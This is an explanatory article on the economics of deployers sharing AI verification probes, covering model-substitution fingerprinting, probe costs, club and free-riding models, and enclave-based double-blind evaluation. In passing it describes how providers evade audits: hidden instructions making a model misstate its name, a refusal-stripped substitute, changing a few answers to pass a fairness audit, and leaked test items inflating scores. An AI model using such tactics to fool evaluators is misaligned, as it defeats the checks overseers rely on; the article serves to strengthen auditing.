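# Sharing AI verification probes among deployers: public goods, free riding and the limits of mechanism design

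## What probes are and how many one deployer would buy

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build the model they use. A bank with a chatbot on its website, or a software house whose engineers use a coding assistant, rents access to another company's model and usually sees little more than its answers. An organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own product or operations is a *deployer*, and the company that makes or serves the system is the *provider*. The deployer cannot look inside the system, so it has to test from outside. A *probe* is an input or task with a known scoring rule, sent to an AI system to test a claim about it. A *probe set* is a collection of probes used together to accept or reject a system.

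Good probes take work to make but almost none to copy, so deployers that rely on similar systems could save money by sharing them. But each deployer would prefer that the others pay, and a widely shared set of probes may reach the providers it is meant to test. Economists have long studied such problems in their work on public goods and on mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when people act in their own interests. This section starts with a deployer that buys probes only for itself.

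### Checking which model answers

A firm that pays a reseller for access to Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, sees only text, so the reseller could serve a cheaper model instead. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded a list price of $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and five cents for the cheapest model tested. A reseller that charged for the first and served the second would keep most of the difference.

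*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formalises the problem. The provider advertises one model but may run another, and the user has to judge from the answers whether the two differ. The substitute can be a smaller model from the same family, or a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Substitution need not be fraud, since a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to wherever there is spare capacity.

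The obvious checks for model substitution work badly. A firm can ask the model its name, but a hidden instruction from the provider will usually make it give another one. Standard exams also fail, because a substitute can score almost the same as the original. Cai and colleagues gave MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, to Llama-3-70B and a quantised copy, and the two scored 78.2% and 77.8%. When the substitute supplied a fifth of the answers, a statistical comparison of the answers themselves flagged the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Those results date from spring 2025, and later methods do better.

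Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, the method of Fang and colleagues, relies on questions near the limit of a language model's knowledge, where the model often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, and other models answer differently. One probe is a question about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The stored answer for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is 126 °C, and a reply within three degrees counts as a match. To build the set, the auditor has the genuine model generate obscure numerical facts, asks it each question again under varied settings, and keeps the questions that get a stable answer. The auditor then runs the whole set on the genuine model once more to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and takes a cautious upper bound on that rate. Finally, the auditor sends the questions to the reseller and reports a different model if there are more mismatches than are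 plausible under that bound. Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers that differed from its stored ones 4.3% of the time, while the model offered as Claude Opus 4.6 on one reselling platform did so 47.9% of the time.

Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest service. On six real platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 access points. A flag shows that the answers differ from the official ones, but not why.

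How far this generalizes is disputed. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertClaim* that a provider may legitimately switch a model's reasoning mode or put its own instructions before the user's, and that such changes can alter behaviour more than substituting a cheaper model does. They ran the released KBF code on honest services, and it wrongly flagged 18.6% of those that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B and all 36 that claimed to run GPT-5.6 Sol. They have a rival method to promote, and KBF had held up in its makers' own trials with varied instructions and temperatures (temperature sets how random a model's replies are). But when honest services ran Qwen3.5-27B with the settings its documentation gives for thinking mode, KBF wrongly flagged them in 67.5% of the audits. A method with that error rate needs repair before anyone ends a contract because of its results. The method proposed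 in *CertClaim* starts from a list of the configurations a provider may use, and rejects the provider's claim only if the answers fit none of them.

### Identity, capability and safety

All of these checks use *identity probes*, which test whether the system is the one named in the contract. The scoring rule compares the system's answers with those of a reference copy, so a repeatable error is as useful as a correct answer. *Capability probes* test whether the system can do a job, such as repairing a program or reading a lease. For these, somebody has to know the right answer or write a test for correct answers. *Safety probes* test whether the system avoids a particular behaviour, such as passing one customer's data to another, and somebody has to decide what counts as a lapse.

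Passing one sort of probe is weak evidence of passing the others. The quantised Llama did as well in the exam as the original, but a firm that had paid for the original would still not have received what it paid for. Conversely, a hospital could have proof that a reseller serves the genuine Claude Opus 4.6 and still not know whether the model reads dosage tables correctly. The faults can coincide, though. One substitute in the CertClaim experiments was a copy of Qwen3.5-27B stripped of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a firm that received it unknowingly would have both an identity fault and a safety fault.

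### What a probe costs

Identity probes can cost almost nothing to make. Fang and colleagues made 3,696 of them for six flagship models for $7.07, about a fifth of a cent each, because the genuine model proposes the questions and supplies the answers. Running a set once against GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in their later tests, cost about 67 cents. The method of Lu and colleagues needs more computing. For one model, it used fifty reference replies to each of 1,600 prompts under each of seven permitted configurations, so machines must generate more than half a million short replies before the audit begins.

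Capability and safety probes often lack this shortcut. An expert has to write the task, and a second expert should confirm the answer, because a set with wrong answers rejects good systems. At $125 an hour, three hours of writing and one of checking would cost an illustrative $500, and a narrow speciality could cost several times as much. Long tasks also make every run more expensive, and a coding session in the CertClaim experiments could last 25 minutes. Part of the cost recurs because models change version and probes leak. A leak is any event by which a provider learns a probe well enough to pass it without having the tested property, after which the probe is no longer useful.

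### The single buyer's problem

Suppose a system has a fault and each probe independently exposes it with probability p. The chance that x probes all miss it is (1 − p)^x, which for small p is very nearly e^(−px). The set therefore finds the fault with probability

D(x) = 1 − e^(−px).

Let v be the loss the deployer expects if testing does not find the fault. This already takes in the chance that the fault exists: a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would cost $5 million gives v = $500,000. Let c be the cost of a probe. The deployer wants to make the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss,

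cx + v·e^(−px),

as small as it can. One more probe costs c and cuts the expected loss by about vp·e^(−px). The deployer should go on buying until the two are equal, which happens at

x = (1/p) ln(vp/c).

This holds if vp is greater than c. Otherwise even the first probe costs more than it saves, and the deployer should buy none. The derivation is a textbook optimisation exercise and does not appear in any of the three auditing papers.

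If p = 0.01, v = $500,000 and c = $500, for example, then vp/c is 10, the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, and the deployer buys about 230 probes. They cost about $115,000 and find the fault 90% of the time. The 10% chance of missing it leaves an expected loss of $50,000, so testing reduces the total expected cost from $500,000 to about $165,000.

A deployer with ten times as much to lose, $5 million, buys only twice as many probes, 460, and reaches 99% detection. A deployer with a tenth as much to lose, $50,000, buys none. Every deployer that does buy probes stops when its remaining expected loss has fallen to c/p, which here is $50,000.

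Price also has little effect on how many probes the deployer buys, but it changes the total bill substantially. At a fifth of a cent per probe, the deployer in the example would buy around 1,480 probes for less than $3, which is too little to justify a consortium. Any financial case for sharing has to rest on the capability and safety probes that experts write by hand.

The model's weak point is its assumption that probes are independent. Two hundred variations of one question may find little more than a handful would. Fang and colleagues also treat probes as independent in their test, but concede that questions sent in the same request can go wrong together.

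### Measured detection against the smooth curve

Under the formula, the first probe is the most useful and each later one adds less. We can check this against the CertClaim experiments, in which Lu and colleagues made a copy of Devstral, an open coding model from Mistral AI, with its weights rounded to 6 bits. They then tried to tell the copy from the original with more and more prompts, using only one of the tests from their full method. This test sends each prompt twice, at two temperatures, and ranks the reply among simulated replies from the original model.

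The table sets their measurements beside two versions of the smooth curve, one drawn through the first measured point and one through the last.

| Prompts | False alarms | Detection, measured | Curve through first point | Curve through last point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 46% |
| 800 | 2.4% | 33.3% | 16% | 71% |
| 1,600 | 1.2% | 91.7% | 29% | 91.7% |

With 400 prompts, the test caught the altered model 8.3% of the time and accused honest services 6.0% of the time, so a set that small is nearly useless. The next 400 prompts raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points, and the 800 after that raised it by 58. The average gain per prompt was still rising over those last 800, but it must soon fall because only eight points remain.

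The evidence is thin. The three rates match one, four and eleven catches in twelve audits, so each probably comes from about a dozen trials. The smooth curve that best fits all three points gives 26%, 46% and 70%. With samples this small, the observed rates could differ that much from the curve by chance, though not often.

There are, however, reasons to expect the pattern. The smooth curve suits faults that a single failure proves, such as a chatbot reading out another customer's account details. A single mismatch on an identity probe is not proof, because the genuine model sometimes departs from its own stored answers too. The auditor has to add up many weak signs and compare the total with a threshold high enough to avoid accusing honest providers, and the total from a short list of prompts rarely exceeds it. In the simplest such test, the detection rate is Φ(d√x − z), where Φ is the cumulative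 normal distribution, d is the strength of the evidence from one probe, x is the number of probes and z is the threshold. Returns rise over part of the range whenever z is above 2, which corresponds to a false alarm rate below about 2.3%.

CertClaim also requires the auditor to rule out all seven configurations permitted for Devstral. If the chance of ruling out each one followed the smooth curve, independently of the others, the chance of ruling out all seven would be (1 − e^(−px))^7, which stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply.

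Lu and colleagues also prove that any test needs at least 2(1 − α − β)²/δ independent observations to catch a substitute with probability 1 − β while accusing honest providers at most a share α of the time. Here δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation, a standard measure of how much the substitute's answers differ statistically from those of the closest permitted configuration. For 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a δ of 0.001 means at least 1,445 observations, and halving δ doubles that minimum.

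Small probe sets may also explain the misses in the KBF study. Fang and colleagues included substitutions that no reseller would profit from, in which a more expensive model was served under a cheaper model's name, and 13 of 85 went undetected. All 13 involved sets of at most 115 probes. But those sets came from fairly weak models, whose correct answers a stronger model can often reproduce, so size may not be the whole explanation.

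Because a probe set has a minimum useful size, a deployer should compare buying a whole set with buying none, rather than adding probes until the next one costs more than it saves. If an undetected substitution would cost the deployer $2,000 and each prompt costs $1, then at the measured rates 400 prompts save $167 and cost $400, and 800 prompts save $667 and cost $800. Only the full set of 1,600 saves more than it costs, $1,833 against $1,600. A deployer that bought a small set first, to see whether testing was worthwhile, would conclude that it was not.

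More prompts do not help against every fault, either. The same test caught a 4-bit copy of Devstral every time with 400 prompts, but it caught blends of Devstral with a quarter or less of its predecessor at most 8.3% of the time, even with 1,600. So p depends on both the probe and the fault, and a deployer that does not know which fault it faces can only guess p.

Apart from that guess, the lone deployer faces a simple problem. It may have to bargain with outside authors who hide their costs, as in ordinary procurement. But it knows what detection is worth to it and has no reason to misstate that value. It also decides who sees the probes, and nobody else benefits from them without paying.

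## How far a shared probe set is a public good

If a second deployer needs the same 230 probes, nobody has to write them again. Economists call a good *non-rival* when one person's use leaves as much of it for everyone else, and *excludable* when its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A sandwich is rival and excludable. Textbooks reserve the term *public good* for goods that are neither, such as a lighthouse beam. A passing ship does not use up the beam, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid.

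Paul Samuelson, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), analysed goods that each person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. He showed that the efficient amount of such a good is the one at which the sum of all users' marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. James Buchanan, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), analysed goods that fall between private and public, using the example of a swimming pool. Several families can share a pool and each pay less, but beyond some number the added crowding outweighs the saving from another subscription. Such a good has a best number of users, and its owners need a way to keep others out.

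Probe sets suffer from crowding too, though here the damage comes from leaks.

### Probes, access and results

Deployers can share the probes themselves, the right to have a system tested on them, or the results of the tests. Rivalry and exclusion work differently for each.

Every member that holds a copy of the probes could leak them. Using the probes also exposes them, because a provider has to receive a question before its system can answer it. Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance test, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* A student remembers few of the questions, whereas an AI provider receives the full text of every one and may store it. The probes are therefore non-rival in that one member's copy takes nothing from another's, but rival in that exposure by one member can make them less useful to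 all. The owner can exclude others only until it shares the probes. After that, only a contract stops a member from passing them on, and the owner may never find out which member did.

Access means that a host keeps the probes and runs them on request. The host can turn anyone away at any time, so exclusion is strong. Each run takes some computing time and exposes the questions to a provider again, but members have no copies to leak.

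A result can be as short as "this reseller's Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 3 March". Any number of deployers can act on it without seeing the probes, and one test can serve every customer of the same service, so the probes need not be exposed more often as more deployers use the result. Keeping a result from outsiders is nearly impossible, because a member can mention it in conversation or switch supplier and let others infer it. Each result applies only to one version in one configuration, and a reseller could serve different models to different customers. Among deployers that buy the same service, though, results come closest to a pure public good.

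Sharing results reduces the probes' usefulness least, but results are also the hardest thing for a pool to charge for.

### How many members a club should have

The deployer in the last section's example spent $115,000 on its probes and cut its expected loss by $450,000. Suppose that it needs a new set each year, that n deployers like it share the set, and that each of them has a 5% chance of leaking it during the year. Suppose also that the leaks are independent and that a single leak makes the set worthless to everybody for the whole year. The set stays secret with probability 0.95^n, so the expected total benefit is

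n × 450,000 × 0.95^n,

and each member's surplus, after an equal share of the cost, is

450,000 × 0.95^n − 115,000/n.

This applies Buchanan's idea with illustrative numbers, and no published study of probes supplies the leak rates. The table gives these results and those for a leak rate of 1%, in thousands of dollars.

| Members | Total benefit, 5% leak rate | Surplus per member, 5% | Total benefit, 1% leak rate | Surplus per member, 1% |
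|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428 | 313 | 446 | 331 |
| 2 | 812 | 349 | 882 | 384 |
| 5 | 1,741 | 325 | 2,140 | 405 |
| 20 | 3,226 | 156 | 7,361 | 362 |
| 100 | 266 | 2 | 16,471 | 164 |

At the 5% rate, the total benefit is highest with 19 or 20 members, at about $3.2 million for either size, but the surplus per member is highest with two, at about $349,000. A third member would save each founder about $19,000 in shared costs, but the added risk of a leak would cost each founder about $20,000.

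The best club size depends on whether anyone else can make a probe set. If, for example, only one hospital group has the records the questions are based on, deployers outside the club get nothing. The club should then admit members until a newcomer's gain no longer exceeds the harm to the others, which happens at 19 or 20 members. If other clubs can form, surplus per member is the better guide. Twenty deployers in a single club would have a combined surplus of $3.1 million, but in ten clubs of two they would have about $7.0 million, even after paying for ten sets.

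If hosting cuts the leak rate to 1% per member, the total benefit peaks at about 100 members, and the surplus per member peaks at about $405,000 in a club of five. Deployers then have much less reason to split up, because twenty in one hosted club get $362,000 each, only about a tenth less than in clubs of five. A more expensive probe set also favours larger clubs. If the set costs $1 million, more than any of these deployers would pay alone, the best club size at the 5% leak rate is eight.

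The peak in the total, however, depends on the assumption that a leak in December wipes out the benefits of the previous January. If a leak only does harm from the day it happens, the total never falls as members join, and levels off at about $8.8 million. The best group size for each member hardly changes, rising from two to three.

Whether the club notices a leak matters even more. A club that noticed at once could order a new set, and with twenty members it would need about one replacement a year, at less than $6,000 per member. The main danger for large clubs is therefore leaks that go unnoticed. To look for them, a club can hold back some probes of the same difficulty as those in use. A system that scores far higher on the probes in use than on the held-back ones has probably seen the former.

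### Evidence that probes wear out

Truong and colleagues cite an example of such a gap. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none out of ten recent ones. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce that split, even in a sample as small as twenty, though the recent problems may have been harder.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from public Python projects for a model to repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at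 least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct repairs.

Those faults were there from the start. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is the evidence that the set degraded with use. The company recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that describes the older set and tracks scores on it, now has the label "Flawed".

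Contamination is common in other benchmarks too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaks inflated scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger. But SWE-bench Verified was public from its first day, so it is good evidence of what full exposure does but not of how quickly a set would lose its usefulness if ten firms held it under contract.

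Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a formal model of wear. A system of true quality q gets the score

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where ξ is a systematic bias, for instance from leaked questions, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the test. Halving B makes the variance of the noise four times as large. Validity is a sum over the test's items,

B = Σ ω φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

in which ω is an item's weight, θ its difficulty and c the capability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability, and z runs from 0 for an unexposed item to 1 for one that model developers can fully predict. An item can therefore lose its value because systems outgrow it or because it leaks.

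Esposito and Zhang also assume that harder items cost more to make, at an increasing rate, which implies that maintaining a test gets more expensive as systems improve. They further assume that a private producer of tests captures only part of the value it creates for society, which implies that it invests too little. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest mostly on the assumptions. Their evidence that suitable experts are scarce is data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that sells expert labour to AI developers and so benefits if buyers believe the labour is scarce.

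Their model suits leaderboards better than deployers. In it, an item is valuable if it separates the best systems from one another, so an item that they all pass is worth almost nothing. A law firm that wants to know whether a system can read a lease does not need a ranking. An old question that every good system passes will still catch a bad one, as long as the question has not leaked. Deployers can therefore keep using many items that a leaderboard would drop, and they should worry more about items leaking than about systems improving.

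### Testing without handing over the probes

A host can stop members from leaking the probes, but it normally still has to send them to the provider. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part, because testing it on the fully hidden part would have meant sending those puzzles through OpenAI's systems. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed several ways to reduce this exposure.

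*Private information retrieval* lets someone fetch an entry from another party's table without revealing which entry it is. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) build an audit on it in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large collection of questions. The provider runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a short cryptographic summary of the answers that would expose any later change. The auditor then picks questions at random and, for each one, sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and zeros elsewhere. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it cannot read, and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can open. With a one-gibibyte table, this took about 0.12 seconds per answer.

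The method's test case is a fairness audit, which compares how often a system decides in favour of people from two groups. If the audit uses 400 questions, half for each group, a provider that exceeds the permitted disparity by one percentage point can hide the excess by changing two answers. If the 400 are instead a secret selection from 2,000, about 220 changes would give the provider a 95% chance of passing, by the formula of Godinot and colleagues. Their theorem shows that this many changes are enough, but not that fewer would fail, although they present the figure as the effort that the method forces on a cheat. Ten changes would bring the disparity across all 2,000 down to the limit and give the provider roughly an even chance of passing.

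Changing more answers makes cheating easier to catch, because the auditor can plant a few questions whose honest answers it already knows. When Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three data sets, hiding the selection of questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

The provider still sees every question a pool of deployers sends, and only the choice of which ones count stays secret. That may be enough for questions that a machine can produce by the thousand. But a pool whose probes cost $500 each would have to hide them among convincing decoys, and the provider could keep the whole collection for next time.

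*Confidential computing* can hide the questions. The test runs in an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. Google DeepMind has used this for what it calls double-blind evaluation, which hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the provider. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August, and Trask and colleagues describe how it works.

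One party rents the enclave. The chip produces a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The provider then uploads its model and the evaluator its questions, each over an encrypted connection. Either may hide part of its code, as long as an automatic check confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the party or parties they chose beforehand.

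The model in the pilot was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI evaluation, tested it on reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which had never shown those prompts to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set on harmful content in a local context. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither side had a secret at stake. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes the software used in both trials. Trask and colleagues give no test scores for the 2026 pilot. The pilot is of interest because two organisations trusted the arrangement with things they wanted to protect.

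Trask and colleagues acknowledge its weak points. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, because rebuilding it from public components would have taken too much work. Google's services also verified the chip's signature. Enclaves are safe assuming the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against a user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. A pool of deployers would do better to insist on a cloud that belongs to someone other than the model's owner.

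Speed is not much of an obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from the chip maker NVIDIA of less than 5% extra computing, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found in tests that, with the right configuration, enclaves run language models at almost normal speed. Legal agreements and code review take most of the effort. The pilot fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many.

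An enclave tests the copy of the model that the provider uploads, but customers may receive something else. To check the live service, somebody has to send it probes in the open. The probes that check a model's identity are the easiest to make, so a pool can use those up on the live service and save its harder-to-make probes for the enclave.

Some tests may not need secrecy. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one that a claim is true. A public program generates the test inputs from a random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the provider has fixed its model. The provider runs the model on all of the inputs and announces a result, such as the share of harmful answers. In the simplest version, it also hands over its verdict on each answer,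 and the auditor checks a random few.

A few checks are enough because a false total requires false verdicts. If the announced share differs from the true one by g, at least a fraction g of the verdicts must be wrong, and x random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − g)^x. For a difference of one percentage point, 300 checks catch the false claim 95% of the time. The provider's workload grows with 1/g², here on the order of 10,000 tests, but the provider runs them only once, and any number of auditors can then check the results.

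This auditing method is about as close to a pure public good as testing gets. An extra auditor doesn't make the test less useful to the others, and each new audit can draw fresh inputs. However, the model has to stay fixed throughout, and a program has to generate the inputs, which rules out most of the probes worth a consortium's money. Generated inputs may also differ from what real customers ask. With real data, each auditor has to collect its own large sample, unless they all trust someone to collect one for them. Couteau and colleagues call their work a framework and do not claim to have built a usable auditing system.

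### Private questions, public methods

Keeping a test secret also prevents the people who rely on it from seeing whether it is any good. OpenAI found the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified by examining the tasks. If a pool's hidden set had the same defects, its members might reject sound systems for years without knowing why.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is the account of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly like this, since its owner keeps the live questions private but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, the American standards institute, takes a similar approach with its face recognition tests, keeping the images private and reporting the results in detail.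 Esposito and Zhang reach a similar view from their model, in which disclosing items reduces a test's validity and disclosing procedures increases it.

For some tests, a sample of the content is also public. AILuminate has public practice prompts and hidden prompts for grading. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* justifies this split as a way to help developers improve without letting them fit their systems to the test. Providers can also use a published design to decide what to train for, and whether they then improve their systems or only their scores depends on their incentives.

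Critics of private testing worry more about the evaluators. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and also ranks their models on hidden tests. Such a company has a reason to write tests that its clients' models will do well on. It may also favour them unintentionally if the same experts write the training data and grade the answers.

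To illustrate this second risk, the post describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the experts of two rival companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and each set of answers was used to train a separate model. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models on 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained model 49% of the time, so the choice of judge changed the result by almost twelve percentage points. However, GPT-4o was close to evenly split, and the experiment doesn't show whether human experts favour their own style as strongly.

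A pool owned by deployers has better incentives than Scale AI, because its members lose money when a bad system passes. The same concern applies, however, if the host also works for providers or if the scoring is subjective. Probes can also contain simple errors, whoever owns them. To check for these, a pool could let each new member inspect ten randomly chosen probes and then retire them. At $500 each, replacing them would cost $5,000. If 16% of the set were faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, the inspection would find at least one faulty probe more than 80% of the time.

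## Free riding when deployers pay voluntarily

The simplest way to fund a shared probe set is to let each deployer decide how much to buy for it. The standard analysis of such arrangements is Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). In their model, each participant chooses a contribution, taking the others' as given, and everyone benefits from the total. They proved that, under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

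No published paper appears to apply this to probes, but the single buyer's formulas need only one change. Suppose the other deployers have already bought y probes and everyone sees every result. A deployer that adds x more pays cx and keeps an expected loss of v·e^(−p(x + y)). It stops buying when

x + y = (1/p) ln(vp/c).

The right-hand side is the number of probes the deployer would buy if it were alone, so the deployer buys only enough to bring the total up to that number. A deployer that would buy 230 alone buys 80 if the others have bought 150, and none if they have bought 230.

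### Ten deployers with equal stakes

Suppose ten deployers identical to the one in the earlier example each have $500,000 at stake and need the same $500 probes. Suppose also that the set never leaks, so that free riding can be considered separately from leaks.

The ten deployers together buy 230 probes, as many as one would buy alone. Another probe would save each deployer about $500, which is what it costs, so nobody has a reason to buy it, even though it would save the group about $5,000.

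Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount counts all ten benefits. With n deployers, the group should go on buying until n·vp·e^(−px) equals c, where x is now the size of the whole set. That gives

x = (1/p) ln(nvp/c),

or about 461 probes and 99% detection. The table compares the outcomes for the whole group, in thousands of illustrative dollars. The surplus is the $5 million that the ten would expect to lose without testing, less their spending and the loss that remains.

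| Arrangement | Probes bought | Detection | Spending | Remaining loss | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 230 each | 90% | 1,151 | 500 | 3,349 |
| Sharing, voluntary payment | 230 in total | 90% | 115 | 500 | 4,385 |
| Sharing, efficient set | 461 in total | 99% | 230 | 50 | 4,720 |

Sharing makes the group about $1.04 million better off even with free riding, because the deployers no longer pay for ten copies of the same 230 probes. The efficient set of probes would add another $335,000, so free riding makes the group miss about a quarter of the possible gain from sharing.

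With n deployers, free riding costs the group (c/p)(n − 1 − ln n), which is about $15,000 for two deployers and $4.7 million for a hundred. As a share of the possible gain from sharing, this loss grows slowly, from 12% for two deployers to 24% for ten and 29% for a hundred. At these stakes, it stays below about 30% for any number of deployers.

Free riding wastes a much larger share of the possible gain when stakes are small. If each of the ten deployers had only $60,000 to lose, free riding would waste about 80% of that gain. At $40,000 each, nobody would buy any probes, although the group would gain $246,000 by buying 208 of them. Deployers too small to test alone therefore lose the most from free riding, relative to what they could gain, and also have the best reason to want a pool.

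### Who pays

In the equal-stakes example the total is always 230, but it can be split in different ways. Each deployer could buy 23, or one could buy all 230, and either way no one would gain by changing how much they buy. (Bergstrom and colleagues' finding of a single equilibrium requires participants to want more of the good as they get richer, whereas the losses here don't depend on wealth.) Each deployer would rather pay nothing, so each has a reason to wait and see whether another buys first, and all ten go untested in the meantime.

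Donations don't help much either. If a foundation gave the pool 100 probes, the deployers would buy 130 instead of 230, and detection would stay at 90%. Economists call this *crowding out*. In the example, a gift adds nothing to the total until it exceeds 230 probes. Bergstrom and colleagues found similarly that a small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, because the recipient's extra giving offsets the other's reduction.

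When one deployer has more at stake than the others, it pays for all the probes. Suppose one of the ten deployers has $1 million to lose and the other nine still have $500,000 each. The large deployer buys about 300 probes for $150,000, which gives 95% detection. One more probe would cost $500 and save each of the others only about $250, so they buy nothing. Each of the nine gets $475,000 worth of protection for free, and the large deployer buys exactly as many probes as it would on its own. The efficient set would have about 470 probes.

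Even a small gap in stakes can lead to free riding. A deployer with $510,000 to lose would buy 232 probes, which is enough to stop the $500,000 deployers from buying any. Real contributions would be less lopsided, since deployers differ in what probes cost them and which faults they fear. But most of a voluntary pool's money would probably still come from one or two members, who get little back for it. Those members may prefer not to join a formal pool, which is a separate problem from free riding within one.

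### When half a set is useless

Under the smooth formula, every probe is worth something. The tests on the altered copy of Devstral suggest that this isn't true for some faults, since 800 prompts caught the altered copy a third of the time and 1,600 caught it 92% of the time.

Suppose two deployers each have $1,500 to lose from that fault and each prompt costs $1. The full set of 1,600 prompts would save a deployer $1,375, which is less than it costs, so neither buys the whole set. Half the set would save a deployer $500 and cost $800. But if one deployer has already paid for 800 prompts, the other saves a further $875 by paying $800 for the rest.

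If each of the two deployers can buy the whole set, half of it or none, there are two equilibria. In one, they split the set and each comes out $575 ahead. In the other, neither buys anything, because each expects the other to buy nothing. Each would pay for half if it trusted the other to do the same, so a credible promise would be enough to solve the problem. The ten deployers face a different problem, because each would rather keep its money even if it knew that the others would pay.

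### When deployers bear only part of the loss

Customers often bear part of the cost of a missed fault, which the analysis so far has assigned entirely to the deployer. A deployer that bears half of a $500,000 loss buys probes as though only $250,000 were at stake. When alone, it buys about 161 probes, which find the fault 80% of the time instead of 90%.

Liability law can in principle correct this. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) starts from an idealised case in which rational, well-informed firms face full liability and no collective-action problems remain, so each firm takes the efficient amount of care. Trout then lists what goes wrong in practice, including *judgment-proofness*, which means that a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it does. If a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of causing $5 million of harm but owns only $2.5 million, its expected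 loss is $250,000, and it buys 161 probes even if the courts work perfectly.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put liability at the centre of their account of why deployers check AI systems too little. They argue that one deployer's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that help all the others, while the deployer pays the whole cost. In slightly simplified notation, their deployers increase their effort until

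κ′(e) = ϑ(1 − τ)L · ∂s/∂E.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort e by one deployer. On the right, L is the amount of work that deployers hand to AI systems, τ measures how well those systems follow human intentions, and s is the share of their work that people can verify, which rises with E, the deployers' combined effort. ϑ is the fraction of society's losses that a deployer takes into account. A planner acting for society would set ϑ at 1. Any lower value yields too little checking, and effort disappears as ϑ approaches zero.

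The condition assumes that each deployer has a stake in losses across the whole economy, which liability law does not normally create. Catalini and colleagues assume a continuum of deployers, each too small for its effort to change the total. A deployer that cared only about its own losses would therefore have no reason to contribute, however strict the law. Effort is positive in their model only because ϑ gives every deployer that wider stake. A court can make a bank pay for harm done by its own chatbot, but it does not usually make the bank pay for harm at a hospital that the bank's tests would have helped prevent.

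If each of the ten deployers bears half of its loss, they buy 161 probes in total, and testing plus undetected faults costs everyone, including customers, about $1.08 million. If each bears its full loss, they buy 230 probes and the cost falls to about $615,000. With the efficient 461 probes, it would be about $280,000. Moving from half to full liability therefore removes a little over half of the excess over the efficient cost, and free riding among the deployers accounts for the rest.

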